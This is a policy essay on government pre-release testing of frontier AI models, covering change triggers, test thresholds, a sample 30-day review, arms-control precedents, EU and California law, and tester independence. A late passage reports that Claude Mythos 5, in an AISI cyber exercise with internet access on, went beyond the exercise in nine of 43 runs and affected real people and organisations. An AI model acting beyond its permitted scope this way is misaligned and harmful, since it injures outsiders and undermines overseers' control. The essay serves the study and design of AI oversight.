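- A *capability trigger* applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters how the model responds to a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked before. The developer then has to repeat the full evaluation.
- A *drift trigger* applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift past a threshold. The developer has to update its documentation.
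- A *component trigger* applies when the developer changes a part such as the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget. The developer has to log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

They offer their numerical thresholds only as examples, and leave open which behaviours should count.

The component trigger is the most useful for an access agreement because the developer knows when it has changed a filter, without having to measure anything. But the proposed list of components leaves out the weights, so a little extra training would require disclosure only if it visibly altered the model's behaviour. A government that has recorded a hash of the weights should ask for notice whenever that hash changes.

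Capability triggers are circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. The cheap behavioural checks can help. A notice of new weights would prompt a drift check costing a few dollars. If that found a shift, the testers would run a short set of capability tests, and a bad result would lead to a full review. New tools or a larger computing budget should trigger the capability tests directly, since they can make a model more dangerous without changing its answers to simple prompts.

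The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the model has an even chance of completing each one. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

or five percentage points. A five-point threshold would be crossed about a third of the time with no change to the model at all. With 3,200 tasks the standard deviation falls to 1.25 points, and a false alarm becomes very rare.

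Small changes can also add up. If the threshold is five points and each of four updates raises the hacking score by three, no single update crosses it, but together they raise the score by twelve. Testers should compare each version with the last one they fully tested, rather than the version just before it.

Developers may try to game any published threshold. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could keep their scores steady on the reference tests while the model changes in ways those tests don't measure. They suggest changing the tests regularly and giving private tests to qualified outsiders, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

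### An illustrative 30-day review

The hypothetical timetable below shows how the clauses might fit into the longest access period in Executive Order 14409, with release to trusted partners planned for day 31.

| Days | Government testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Agree the test plan and where each test will run | Signs the declaration and logs the hashes |
| 1–2 | Check the hashes and repeat some of the developer's own tests | Helps to find mistakes in the setup |
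| 3–9 | Explore the safeguards-removed variant with unclassified questions | Supplies chips, tools and an engineer |
| 10–16 | Train the model on worked examples and start long hacking runs | Does the training if the weights can't leave |
| 17–20 | Run the classified tests | Approves the code or interface, without seeing the questions |
| 21–23 | Test the planned public configuration and store its answers | Freezes that configuration |
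| 24 | Deliver provisional findings | Begins a reply |
| 25–29 | Test any fixes | Logs new hashes for whatever it changes |
| 30 | Sign a record of the access, the results and any open questions | Signs it too, or records its objections |
| After release | Repeat the checks through ordinary accounts | Logs changes and keeps the tested snapshot |

Suppose the developer retrains the model on day 26 to fix a flaw the testers found. The remaining four days are enough to confirm the fix and repeat the most important capability tests, but not to repeat three weeks of testing. The developer could delay the release, launch the older snapshot with a stricter filter, or launch the new one with a note in the record that testing was incomplete. The agreement should allow all three options and require the developer to be open about which it chooses.

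A review like this would strain CAISI. If it took ten people, and five developers each submitted four models a year, the office would need more than 16 people on reviews at all times, out of a staff of about 30. At $200,000 per person, they would cost about $3.3 million a year. The office's annual allocation is $10 million according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, or about $15 million according to Transformer. The work would also arrive in bunches. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

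The main drawback for the developer is delay. A rival may release something better during a month-long review, and the review would also occupy engineers and chips. Much of it could overlap with the developer's own testing before release. A company would probably still resist a full review of every model, so a shorter one for minor releases would make sense.

AISI's cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days in November. They covered only part of what a full review would, but the illustration still requires considerably more than developers are known to give now.

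### How treaties handled doubtful findings

Under arms control treaties, a suspicious observation rarely led straight to an accusation. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise doubts in private. Soon afterwards, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design, which might have broken the limit on missile launchers. Soviet officials said they were bunkers for launch crews, and American analysts agreed after gathering more evidence.

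The commission also handled Soviet complaints. American crews had put large shelters over missile silos during work on the silos, and Soviet officials objected that the shelters interfered with satellite monitoring. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather but eventually made them about half the size, and neither side had to admit a violation.

Later treaties added procedures for resolving questions on site. A New START inspector who couldn't account for something could ask the host to explain it. If the explanation wasn't enough, the inspector could have the host photograph the object, and could record the ambiguity in the inspection report. The two governments could then take it up in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has ten days to answer another's request for clarification.

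These procedures work for misunderstandings but are much less effective when one side has deliberately broken the rules. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade it. Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking spacecraft and did not concede the violation until 1989. In January 2019, Russia answered American accusations about its 9M729 missile by showing journalists and foreign military officers a launcher and what it said was the missile's canister. American officials stayed away because looking at a canister doesn't reveal the missile's range.

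Access agreements have the same weakness if the developer chooses what evidence to show. An engineer's presentation about why a hash changed would be equivalent to the canister. The agreement should let the testers choose the evidence, such as the log entries for a particular week or a new run of the stored snapshot.

A consultation body can't resolve a dispute if one side won't attend. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. American officials denied this and asked for a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Russia agreed to one in Cairo that November, then called it off just before it was due to start. In January 2023 the State Department formally found Russia in breach of New START, and the next month Russia announced that it was suspending its participation.

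The United States responded in stages. In March it withheld the detailed data on its forces that the two countries exchanged twice a year. In June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles and sharing flight-test data, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It kept to the treaty's limits on weapons and offered to reverse all these measures if Russia complied again, but Russia never did.

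The response was proportionate, but it put little pressure on Russia, which had already decided it could do without American data. New START also required three months' notice before a country withdrew, and Russia avoided this by calling its decision a suspension, which the treaty did not provide for. An access agreement could require similar notice before either side stops cooperating, whatever it calls the decision, and keep the duties in force for any model already under review.

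### What a government can do about a refusal

If a developer refuses to explain a failed check, a government with only a voluntary agreement can begin by going public. Publicity had some effect in the Gemini dispute, but it can be slow, and governments hesitate to criticise companies whose goodwill they need. When Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI in September 2026, the Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

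Governments are also large customers. A purchasing contract could require the supplier to log the hashes of every model it serves and to answer testers' questions, and let the government withhold payment if it doesn't. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly makes false statements to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. But a company may run a separate version for government customers, so the contract would have to say that it covers the public version too. Procurement also gives governments little leverage over a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

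If the government withdrew its cooperation, both sides would suffer. The developer would lose the government's expertise on weapons and hacking, and the credibility of having government tests in the system card. The government would lose early access to the model just when it had become suspicious. Withdrawal makes more sense as a temporary measure. For example, the government could refuse to help select trusted partners until the developer answers.

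The remaining option is law. Export controls can stop a release abroad, but they were not designed for disputes over a missing log entry. A narrower power to demand documents and run a test would be more proportionate. Britain's Labour Party came close to promising one. Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. TIME notes that by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI in order to stay closer to Washington.

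### Binding duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act does give such powers to a public authority, the European Commission. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer that refuses access. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

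The Act describes these duties in general terms. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act but has to show compliance another way.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
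|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes | Only as a promise by companies that sign | Yes |
| What must the developer report? | Technical documents and serious incidents | A detailed report on each model by the time it goes on the market | A public report with each new model, and critical safety incidents |
| Can officials test the model? | The Commission can demand access | The Code adds access for independent evaluators | No |
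| What counts as a change? | General terms | A change that undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | A "substantially modified" model |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation |

The Code is voluntary, but it comes closer than either law to the clauses an access agreement needs. Signatories agree to let outside evaluators study versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts without permission. They must also update their report on a model before releasing a change that undermines its conclusions. Abraham and Bucknall's criticism still applies, because the developer must judge whether a change is serious enough to require an update. The Commission's guidelines give a numerical threshold for changes by other companies, but it is based on the computing used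 for further training, so it can't be used to identify an important new filter or tool.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lied in a published report could be penalised even if California never tested the model. The fine is small for a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU Act, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

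Neither law requires routine government testing before release. The Commission's powers are better suited to investigating a model already on the market, where they could help when a check fails. An access agreement can provide access before release, and the law can serve as a backup if the developer stops responding.

### Can anyone rely on the tester?

Inspectors can fail too, and in the autumn of 2026 both governments' testers had problems of their own.

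The British problem began with Mythos 5.1, the first model Anthropic had released without giving it to AISI. Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

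A senior American official said the White House made the request because the developers are American companies and because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes the same security concern, which is legitimate because a new model may find flaws in software that American agencies use. But the request let one government decide whether another could carry out a check, even though the company and AISI had their own arrangement.

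Washington reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By November, AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) calls the reversal a big win for Britain and expects a new disagreement because the British government was preparing to call for international regulation. Nothing made public prevents Washington from repeating the request. AISI could reduce the damage by asking developers to provide the hashes and the stored snapshot later if another government delays its access.

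CAISI's independence is in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. Cairncross's office asked companies to withhold models from AISI. The Associated Press's account of staff reporting informally to the White House relies on two unnamed former officials.

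Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and the critics' concern is harder to dismiss while the centre has no permanent head and publishes no reviews. By contrast, American car-safety officials publish their crash-test data, so buyers and manufacturers can challenge it.

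The NSA's role raises a different concern because its director both helps set the threshold for covered models and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors but leaving the final decision to the agencies. Liu argues that the federally funded research centres suggested for the job already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and that limits on their outside work keep them financially independent of AI companies. But the centres depend on Defense Department funding, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

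Testers can also do harm by accident. In one AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report on the incident and no longer enables internet access by default. An access agreement should require testers to contain the model and report accidents to the developer, and it should specify who pays for any damage.

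Using two testers would guard against several of these failures. If CAISI and AISI each tested the same snapshot, identified by its hash, and recorded their conclusions before comparing them, it would be harder for either government to hide a bad result. The developer would have to accept twice the work and the risk of a leak from either tester.

### The case for voluntary, confidential agreements

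A company may show more to a tester it chose to invite. If the tester's report could become evidence in a prosecution, the company has little reason to hand over a version of its model without safeguards or describe its weakest filter. A voluntary agreement can also change more quickly than a law. A law written in 2024 might have guaranteed testers a login and some documents, but it would probably have left out fine-tuning or access to the model's reasoning.

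Confidentiality has practical benefits too. The developer can fix a flaw before attackers read about it, and the government can use classified tests. The Standing Consultative Commission got the United States to make the shelters smaller partly because its meetings were private. AISI's record also supports confidentiality, since developers have given it non-public tools and published several of the weaknesses it found.

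The arguments against voluntary, confidential testing are strongest for the models that matter most. A developer with something to hide can decline the test. Secrecy also protects the testers from criticism, because outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing wrong, lacked the access it needed, or found a serious problem that officials chose not to disclose.

Much of what is now secret could be published. A blank copy of the agreement, with its definitions and deadlines, and a one-page record of each completed review would reveal no test questions or trade secrets. Dealing with developers that refuse to cooperate is harder, and a limited legal duty seems justified. It would require developers of the most capable models to declare them, keep the tested snapshot and answer questions about a failed check. The deeper tests could remain voluntary so that testers and companies could keep adapting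 them.
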